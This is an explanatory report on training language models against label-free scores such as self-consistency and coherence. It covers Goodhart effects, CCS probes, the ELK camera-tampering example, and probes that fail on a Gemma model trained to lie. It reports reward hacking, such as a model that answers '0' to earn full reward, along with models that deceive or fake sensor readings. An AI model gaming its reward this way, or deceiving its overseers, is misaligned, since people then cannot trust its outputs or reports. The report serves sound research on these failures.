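# What happens when label-free tests of AI understanding are used as training targets

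## What is a label-free test of understanding, and what changes when it becomes a target?

A label-free test of understanding scores an AI system's answers without using the correct ones. In machine learning, a *label* is the correct answer that someone has attached to a question, like an entry in an exam's answer key. A label-free score depends only on the system's answers or internal states. For example, it can measure whether the answers agree with one another or how well some of them predict the rest. Researchers first used such scores to examine language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many now train models to achieve high scores, which changes how strongly a high score indicates understanding.

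The simplest reason to want a label-free test is cost. People, often experts, have to write answer keys, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this prohibitively expensive as training grows. They add that once a model matches or passes the experts, nobody can reliably write the key, whatever the budget. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The people were right 60% of the time, while a language model trained on the true labels reached 80%. A developer who used the human guesses as the key would have trained the model on labels less accurate than the predictions it was capable of making.

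Some questions have no answer key, or none yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied three kinds in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*: the value of a single chess position, as judged by an engine stronger than any human; forecasts of events that have not happened; and legal judgments such as bail, where jailing a suspect makes it impossible to see what the suspect would have done if free.

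This report uses "understanding" in a philosophically modest sense. A system understands a subject to the extent that its answers are right because something in it tracks the subject, and stay right on new cases. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 without learning to multiply can answer every question on the table but can't work out 13 × 14. No label-free score measures understanding directly, because the definition requires right answers and these scores don't check answers against known correct ones. They measure other properties that the answers of a system that understands usually have.

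### Three families of test

A **consistency score** measures how much a system's answers agree across repeated samples, across paraphrases of a question, or between a statement and its negation. People often check each other's consistency too. If a guest mentions a nut allergy on Monday and denies having one on Thursday, one of those statements is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues describe a general test that uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, chosen so that whenever the questions stand in P, the true answers must stand in Q. A model fails if its answers break Q. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage to be consistent. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues tested the superhuman chess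 engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 pawnless positions, which they rotated and mirrored in ways that should leave their value unchanged. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the engine's evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a system's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

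A **coherence score** records how well the other answers in a set predict each one. Crossword solvers rely on this: someone who doubts 7 across checks it against the words running through it, with no need for the printed solution. Wen and colleagues apply the same idea to lists of maths solutions, each marked true or false. They hide one mark, show a language model all the others, and measure the probability that the model gives to the hidden mark. Doing this for every mark and adding up the logarithms gives what they call mutual predictability:

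$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a solution, $y_i$ is its mark, and $D$ is the whole marked list. The sum is high when the marks follow a single idea that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. But that idea could be something other than correctness, and marking every solution "true" also scores well. Wen and colleagues therefore add logical rules, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true.

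A **compression score** counts the bits needed to describe some data, or a system's answers, under a given model, and a lower score is better. For example, "every 20 minutes from 6:00 to midnight" replaces a column of 55 bus departures, and anyone who can write the short version has found the pattern in the long one. Prediction and compression are closely tied because, under an ideal code, a symbol to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A symbol predicted at 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and a symbol predicted at 1/1024 takes ten. Training methods described by He and colleagues use this link by rewarding a model for predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the text serves as an answer key that nobody had to write. The choice of what to compress matters a good deal, because a system can make its own answers shorter to describe by making them duller, but it can't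 alter a text from outside.

### One question, eight answers

Arithmetic word problems show how a consistency score works. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. A *pretrained model* has learned only by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, and has picked up a fair amount of arithmetic that way. To get an answer from it, a program draws tokens one after another according to the model's probabilities. The result is a *sampled answer*, and a second sample may differ from the first because the drawing involves chance.

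*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Google's PaLM-540B model. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? When the model always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 through different reasoning steps. Suppose we sample eight answers, and five are 25, two are 40 and one is 45. The majority answer is 25 and the consistency score is 5/8. We can compute both without knowing the correct answer.

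Wang and colleagues expected this to work because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, they found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority was highly correlated with accuracy. But that correlation holds for particular models and problems, and it can fail. If most samples leave out Henry's last 15 miles, they agree on the wrong answer, 40, and the score is just as high. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning can make a model's errors cluster rather than scatter, and cites work in which agreement tracked correctness only weakly.

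### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people rely on a regularity of this kind. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving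 ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That version is too blunt here, because a measure can become a target in more than one way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In Henry's case the goal is understanding arithmetic and the proxy is the 5/8. The paper also distinguishes selection, which keeps whichever of the available states score well, from intervention, which changes the system itself and so can change whatever made the proxy informative.

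### Four uses of one score

People do four things with a score like Henry's 5/8, and each sends a different amount back into the model.

**Observing** means that a researcher draws the samples, records the score and leaves the model unchanged. The score is then a *diagnostic*, and it is only as reliable as the original regularity, which is sometimes very reliable. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four AI models on eye charts, each in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode. The study put no pressure on any model to agree with the others. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority reading of the whole pool had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. One combination, for example, agreed with the majority 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time. However, this is only eight data points on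 one task, and the majority came from several different models, while Henry's comes from one.

**Checking a finished system** produces a single pass-or-fail result. The developer trains the model without using the agreement score, then applies the score at the end as a *held-out check*. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer doesn't release it. Training is over by then, so the result can't change the model's behaviour.

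**Choosing among candidates**, or *model selection*, uses the test to rank models. A developer might have twenty finished versions of the arithmetic model, or twenty *checkpoints* (copies saved at different moments of one training run), and keep the one whose samples agree most. The score doesn't change any of the twenty. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit from the test into the outcome, and a choice among twenty carries at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. Some of that is luck, because picking the highest value of an imperfect proxy also picks favourable noise, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. Developers also tend to look at which settings scored well and try more like them, so by the third or fourth round the score is shaping what they build. Majority voting is a milder form of selection that chooses among a model's answers to a single question without changing the model.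 It raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

**Training on the score** sends it back into the model's every part. A *reward* is a number that the training program attaches to a sampled answer. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and a *gradient step* is a small simultaneous change to all of them, in the direction that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used agreement as the reward: 1 for a sample that matches the most common answer, 0 for any other. The program subtracts the average reward for the question to get each sample's *advantage*, $A(y)$, and moves the parameters along

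$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which that log-probability rises fastest.

With Henry's eight samples the average reward is 5/8, so each "25" has an advantage of +3/8 and every other answer has −5/8. The training step therefore makes 25 more likely and the other answers less likely. If five of the eight samples had said 40, the same calculation would have made 40 more likely and the correct answer less likely. The program then draws fresh samples from the altered model, takes a new majority and repeats, so each step changes the standard that the next one uses. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions with 32 samples each, which allowed up to 512 rewards per step, and their runs lasted hundreds of steps.

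The method is appealing because Shafayat and colleagues' models at first improved about as fast as models trained with the answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites many projects that use majority votes or related signals as rewards, and several in which training collapsed. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems and received the full reward for it.

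*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on tests for AI systems with unwanted aims, illustrates the difference between checking and training with an example. Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French, and both will judge by whether a person can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice asks strangers on the street, and the first who can translate it almost certainly speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French. The test is the same, but the people Bob tests had a chance to adapt to it. Training gives a model that chance at every step. Using the test to choose among candidates falls between the two cases, and is closer to Bob's the more each round of scores guides the next.

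The first question is when training on a label-free score improves a model's understanding, and when it raises only the score. The second is whether it is safe to use the score just for checking and choosing, rather than training, and how much of this can be done before the score fails in the same way.

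## Which systems can score perfectly while understanding nothing?

A *degenerate solution* is a system that scores well on a label-free criterion without the understanding the criterion was meant to show. Training raises a score in any way available, so it matters how many such solutions exist. There are roughly four kinds, and a few quiz questions about Australia are enough to tell them apart.

The simplest such system gives the same answer to everything. If it says "yes" to every question, its repeated samples agree, its answers to paraphrases agree, each answer is perfectly predictable from the others, and the whole output compresses to one word. It fails a negation test, because it says yes both to "Is Canberra the capital?" and to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?". But a system that gives every statement a probability of 50% passes that test too, because its probabilities for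 a statement and its negation add up to 100%. Similarly, a chess engine that called every position a draw would pass all the rotation tests of Fluri and colleagues, although Leela, a superhuman engine, sometimes fails them.

Another system has a stable but wrong belief. However the question is phrased, it says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and Canberra is not. Its consistency score is perfect because its answers never change. The mistake is local, though, so the system may also say that Parliament meets in the capital and that Parliament meets in Canberra. A score that compares many answers might detect this contradiction.

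A system could answer from a consistent fiction, such as a novel in which Sydney became Australia's capital in 1901 and Parliament, the ministries and the embassies are all there. Its answers would all support one another, so checking more of them would only turn up more support.

The last kind of system bases its answers on a *salient non-truth feature*, a property other than correctness that the model represents strongly. It might say "yes" to whatever the questioner seems to hope for, or to statements with a cheerful tone. Such a property is stable and often flips when a statement is negated, so answers based on it can pass the same tests as answers based on truth. This kind of system is also the hardest to notice, because on an easy set of questions its answers may happen to match the correct ones.

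### A million consistent answer sheets

A system scores perfectly on negation if it gives every statement and its negation opposite marks, whether or not those marks are correct. Twenty statements and their negations make forty sentences, which can be marked true or false in 2^40 ways, about 1.1 trillion. If each pair must get opposite marks, the marks on the twenty statements determine the rest. That leaves 2^20, or 1,048,576, answer sheets with a perfect score, only one of which marks every sentence correctly.

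The rule rejected all but about one sheet in a million, but the sheets that passed had on average ten of the twenty statements right, no better than coin tosses. Only about 2% of them had fifteen or more right.

Richer logical rules remove many more. Suppose the statements compare the heights of five mountains, two at a time, as in "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C". There are ten comparisons, so there are 1,024 ways to mark them. Most are contradictory, such as those that make A higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Removing the contradictory ones leaves 120 sheets, one for each possible order of the five mountains. No further rule of logic can reduce that number, because logic rules out only contradictions and the false orders don't contain any.

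Training does not pick a sheet at random, so the count doesn't give the probability of ending up with any particular one. A model trained on an atlas may be much more likely to produce one order than any of the other 119. The count does show that this bias must come from something other than the rules.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the clearest bet that few sheets would survive in practice. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that truth obeys consistency rules that few other features inside a language model are likely to obey, so searching for a feature that obeys them should find truth. Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier called a *probe*. The probe reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as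 it processes a text.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method builds two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It runs the model on both and records the activations at the last token. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this step, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the word itself. The probe takes a weighted sum of what is left and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true. Write $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

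$$L=\underbrace{\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it has the fifty-fifty solution described above. The confidence term is there to block that solution, by demanding that at least one of the two probabilities be close to 0. It can't work alone either, since a probe that calls both texts false satisfies it. A few cases show how the terms combine:

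| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom two rows are a problem because both have a perfect loss, even though "cats are mammals" is marked true in one and false in the other.

Burns and colleagues noted part of this problem, that the loss leaves open which side of the probe means "true". In their evaluations, they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also proposed a way to settle it without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false. The side where the probe puts that joined statement is therefore the false side. This works if the model handles "and" properly. It rules out the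 sheet with every answer reversed, but not a consistent fiction, where "and" also behaves correctly.

CCS did well for its time, reaching an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put absurd question-and-answer pairs in front of the questions (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, for instance). The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that CCS detects what a model knows regardless of what it outputs, because Burns and colleagues found much the same effect when the answers in front were correct, so the odd format may have caused the drop.

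### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the optimum

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection with knowledge. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let the probe be $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The consistency term is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$. The confidence term, $\min\{h,1-h\}^2$, is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h$.

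Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a more general result. They first corrected the confidence term, which originally rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. With that correction, replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ on any set of questions leaves any probe's loss unchanged. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 on some question. The flip turns these into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term and the corrected confidence term are both 0.01 before and after the flip, while the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Flipping the right questions can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for anything else without changing the loss.

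These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a simple weighted sum of activations can express them. Such a sum probably can't pick out questions with an even number of letters, because the model has little reason to represent whether the count is even. The practical question is whether models strongly represent other properties that obey the rules. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting such properties.

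They first tested CCS on film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and it separated positive reviews from negative ones well. Then they added one word to the end of every prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. They had trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points, and a substantial number of them now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods with no consistency rule also switched to the planted word. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and the other sorted the activations into two clusters.

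Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of their examples, so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of the model T5 tuned to follow instructions showed the same effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion.

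In another test, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic but left out Alice's answer for the text in question. Alice sorted correctly except when the topic was a company, which Alice refused to name out of dislike for capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while doing well on all the other topics. The methods without a consistency rule mostly still gave the right answer, so CCS was, if anything, easier to mislead.

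In all of these experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did encode the truth. The label-free methods found a more prominent feature instead.

### What later work kept

CCS and the models in these experiments are now outdated, but the contrast pairs have held up better than the loss. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, PCA on the differences within each pair reached 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS, without using any rule about probabilities.

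Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explained why by training probes on each half of the loss separately, using Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81%, and the consistency term alone gave 60%. The consistency term, which is meant to capture the logic of truth, therefore contributed rather little. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In well-made contrast pairs, the difference between true and false is often one of those directions.

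When truth isn't the strongest difference between the two halves of a pair, Schouten and Bloem's method can show what is. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that lists every direction in which the halves differ, ranked by strength. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, CCS had done little better than guessing. The top direction on the list was sentiment, meaning whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second was probably truth, since it gave 70% accuracy. The list doesn't name the directions, so Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading examples and truth by checking against the labels.

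Others tried to remove the competing features beforehand. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS already removes one prominent feature by hand, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) questions a different assumption, that truth and falsehood are mirror images in the activations. It found that they are not in the 16 models it studied, and that the models also carry a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. A method that forces every statement onto one of two opposite sides cannot capture that signal.

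The warning about salient features has also held up. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends it to newer methods and more realistic data.

### Ten cameras and a diamond

Planted words and invented opinions are accidents of the data, but a fiction can also be coherent because something built it to be. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. In this example, an AI system predicts what cameras will show after various actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good, including some that tamper with the cameras.

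Suppose ten cameras guard a diamond in a vault, a case ARC also uses. A natural label-free test is whether the ten pictures are consistent, showing the same diamond from ten angles under the same light. Normally they are, because there is one diamond in the room. But a thief who feeds all ten cameras from one computer model of the room gets pictures that are just as consistent. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes the general point that readings can be coherent either because the world is coherent or because someone designed a fiction to look coherent. The fake may even score higher, since real cameras have dust on the lens and clocks that drift.

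ARC compares this to a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a number $n$, picks a random smaller number $a$, and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and almost all other numbers fail for most choices of $a$. The test is label-free in the sense that nobody needs to know the factors of $n$. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every $a$, so repeating the test never reveals that it isn't prime. It passes for a different reason than a prime does, because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all happen to divide 560.

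Mathematicians later found tests that 561 fails, so cases that tie under one criterion may still differ under another. ARC hopes for something similar with sensors. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why predicted pictures show a diamond, then checking whether that reason still applies to a new case. This works only if any two sufficiently different reasons can be told apart in practice. ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms gives maybe a 20% chance that a version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

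A simpler fix is to reward the system for varying its answers, so that it doesn't give the same reassuring one every time. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a system could beat this by treating the prediction model's internal state as a random number and using it to choose among the possible worlds that fit the footage. The answers then vary and fit the footage, but none of them reports what the prediction model has computed about the vault.

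### Why more data doesn't help

In all these cases two sets of answers tie, and they tie for a structural reason. Let $C(\ell, D)$ be the score that a criterion gives to a labelling $\ell$ of some unlabelled data $D$. Suppose there is a swap $s$, such as reversing the answers to certain questions, that never changes the score:

$$C(s(\ell),D)=C(\ell,D)\quad\text{for every } D.$$

If $\ell$ is the true labelling, then $s(\ell)$ is a false one with the same score, whatever $D$ contains. More data therefore cannot separate the two. It usually helps by averaging out noise until a small real difference becomes visible, but here the difference is exactly zero. With the negation rule, extra questions make things worse, because each new statement doubles the number of perfect sheets. Farquhar and colleagues liken their result to an earlier finding by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that unlabelled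 data alone seemingly cannot identify the separate factors behind a set of images or other observations.

How serious this problem is depends on how many rival features also pass the test. Burns argued in a 2022 essay that a model would have few truth-like features, so one could list them all and work out which is the model's knowledge. If there were eight, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels could be enough, since each label can halve the list. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly as consistent as knowledge is. They expect the same rivals to be a problem for methods that add more consistency rules. The proof doesn't settle this disagreement about how many such features models contain.

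Labels can distinguish two properties only if they cover cases where the properties differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with allies, using the true bit as the label. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the labels fit both equally well, however many there are. Jayabahu then tested the probe on conversations with rivals, using a score on which 1 means that it ranks every case correctly, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every case is backwards. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the probe scored 0.006. Someone who took it for a truth detector might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe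 trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two properties, but it does show that the true bit could still be read from the activations.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version for systems trained on feedback. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two policies give identical answers throughout training and differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem states that if training does not favor any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce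 the one that imitates the evaluator, even though the evaluator made no mistakes during training. A label-free criterion gives less information than that engineer does. Real training does favor some systems over others, and these biases determine which of the equally scoring systems it produces.

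## Why does training find the empty solutions instead of the intended one?

A model that understands arithmetic and one that answers "0" to everything score the same on self-agreement, so the score alone doesn't determine which one training will produce. Four mechanisms make empty solutions, like the second model, more likely. They can work at the same time, and the evidence for them ranges from a proof to a few suggestive experiments.

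### Training leaves the models on which the score worked

Researchers found that agreement goes with accuracy in ordinary models, which nobody had trained to agree. Training on agreement produces models unlike those. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants, some of which matter more here than others.

Picking high scores also picks favourable noise, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls *regressional Goodhart*. Its example is picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be better than average, but by less than their height suggests. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a candidate who scores two units above average is on average only one unit above average on the goal, so the remedy is to expect less. In this simple model, a higher score always goes with a higher expected value of the goal, so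 regressional Goodhart explains disappointing gains but not a fall in accuracy.

*Extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, can explain a fall. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that are accurate in ordinary weather but read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. They also describe a subtler form, in which the relationship stays the same but people have fitted too simple a formula to it, such as a straight line that matches a slight curve only over a short range. Agreement scores are open to both problems. Few ordinary models give the same answer in every sample to every hard question, so studies of them provide little evidence about what near-perfect agreement means. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

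In *causal Goodhart*, an intervention changes whatever connected the proxy to the goal. The simplest case is metric manipulation, as when a teacher alters the grades and nobody learns anything. Agreement among a model's answers is just as easy to manipulate. If PaLM-540B always chooses the most likely next token, all eight of its answers about Henry's bike trip are 40, which is wrong but gets a perfect consistency score. Choosing tokens this way removes the randomness without changing what the model knows. A gradient step can do much the same by concentrating the model's probabilities until its samples hardly vary.

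Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a milder case, in which the intervention acts on a cause shared by the proxy and the goal. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two different tests, but the remaining differences between pupils then have other causes, so a good score on one test predicts the other less well. Similarly, training on agreement might make a model more careful and so improve both its agreement and its accuracy, but the agreement score could still become a worse guide to accuracy.

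The last variant, *adversarial Goodhart*, requires an agent with goals of its own. The usual illustration is the story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A model that recognised the test and had some reason to pass it would be another example. But label-free training can collapse without such a model, because the reward and the gradient steps are enough to cause it.

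These categories don't determine whether over-optimising a proxy is useless for the goal or harmful to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and strong Goodhart's law. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the proxy misses the goal by a very large amount. A consistency score can't exceed 1, so its errors have no literal long tail. But a model that answers "0" to everything has about the largest error the scale allows, and such models are so rare among ordinary ones that a survey would probably miss them.

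The variants describe the failure well, but they don't predict when it will start or which empty solution will result.

### Agreement is weaker evidence when training has caused it

Suppose two people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and on some question where both answers were equally likely beforehand, they agree. If they worked independently, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree on 68% of questions, and on those they are right 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the time. If one of them simply copies the other, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. Between these extremes, the second person might copy on some questions and work independently on the rest:

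| How often the second person copies | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 81% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

Both people remain 80% accurate throughout. Their agreement rises to 100%, and by then it is worth no more than one person's word.

Even before training, a model's samples partly duplicate each other. They are drawn separately, but they all come from the same parameters, so a misunderstanding in the parameters affects every sample. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of what the model usually answers, but not more evidence that the usual answer is right.

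On maths problems, agreement can be good evidence that an answer is right even when solvers are usually wrong, because their mistakes scatter. For example, if two independent solvers are each right 20% of the time and their mistakes spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers, they agree on the right answer in 4% of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.64%, so they are right 86% of the time when they agree. Rewarding the most common answer removes this benefit, because the mistakes stop scattering once the model has learned to settle on one answer.

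Philosophers have a long-running debate about the same point. In 1946 C. I. Lewis observed that even relatively unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, though Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough. Erik Olsson, who recounts the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, proved in 2002 that on the standard definition of independence Lewis was right. Let $A$ be the story, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two reports of it. If only the truth of $A$ links the reports, Bayes's theorem gives

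$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\cdot\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\cdot\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}.$$

A witness with no credibility is equally likely to tell the story whether or not it is true, so that witness's fraction is 1. Two such fractions multiply to 1, so agreement between two such witnesses doesn't change the odds. Agreement between witnesses who are even less reliable is misleading. If two independent people each answer only 40% of yes-or-no questions correctly, perhaps because the questions are tricky, they are right only 31% of the time when they agree.

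### Does more coherence mean more truth?

If the sources are independent and credible, a more coherent set of reports ought to be more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no ranking by coherence can guarantee this, as long as the ranking depends only on the probabilities of the statements. They compare two sets of three statements. Before any reports come in, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how they are likely to be wrong:

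| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Three equally reliable sources then each report one of the statements. Let $x$ be the probability that a source reports its statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as $1-x$. With $a_i$ for the initial chance that $i$ of the statements are false, the probability that all three are true becomes

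$$\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3}.$$

At a reliability of 0.9, this is 61% for set A and 65% for set B. At a reliability of 0.5, it is 17% for set A and 15% for set B. Good sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so the cases with one false statement matter most, and set A has more of those. With poorer sources, the many cases in set B with two false statements also matter. Good sources therefore provide a counterexample to any measure that ranks A as more coherent, and poor sources provide one to any measure that ranks B as more coherent.

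Olsson later proved a similar theorem for just two witnesses who report the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. For any coherence measure whose value for the pair depends on the starting probabilities, one can choose the chance that the witnesses are reliable so that the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

Some philosophers accept these theorems but think they matter less than they appear to. A measure that fails to indicate truth in some cases can still indicate it in most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Angere found that higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost every established measure. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure and show that it tracks truth better than its rivals. They argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence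 is lacking.

Others reject a premise. Michael Huemer, who gave an early argument for Lewis's side, later decided the standard definition of independence was wrong. Several authors would hold more things equal when comparing two sets, although this risks making coherence indicate truth by definition. Philosophers also disagree about whether requiring credible witnesses is fair to people who think coherence is what justifies beliefs. A review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether a genuine coherentist can accept the requirement. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that coherentists never denied it.

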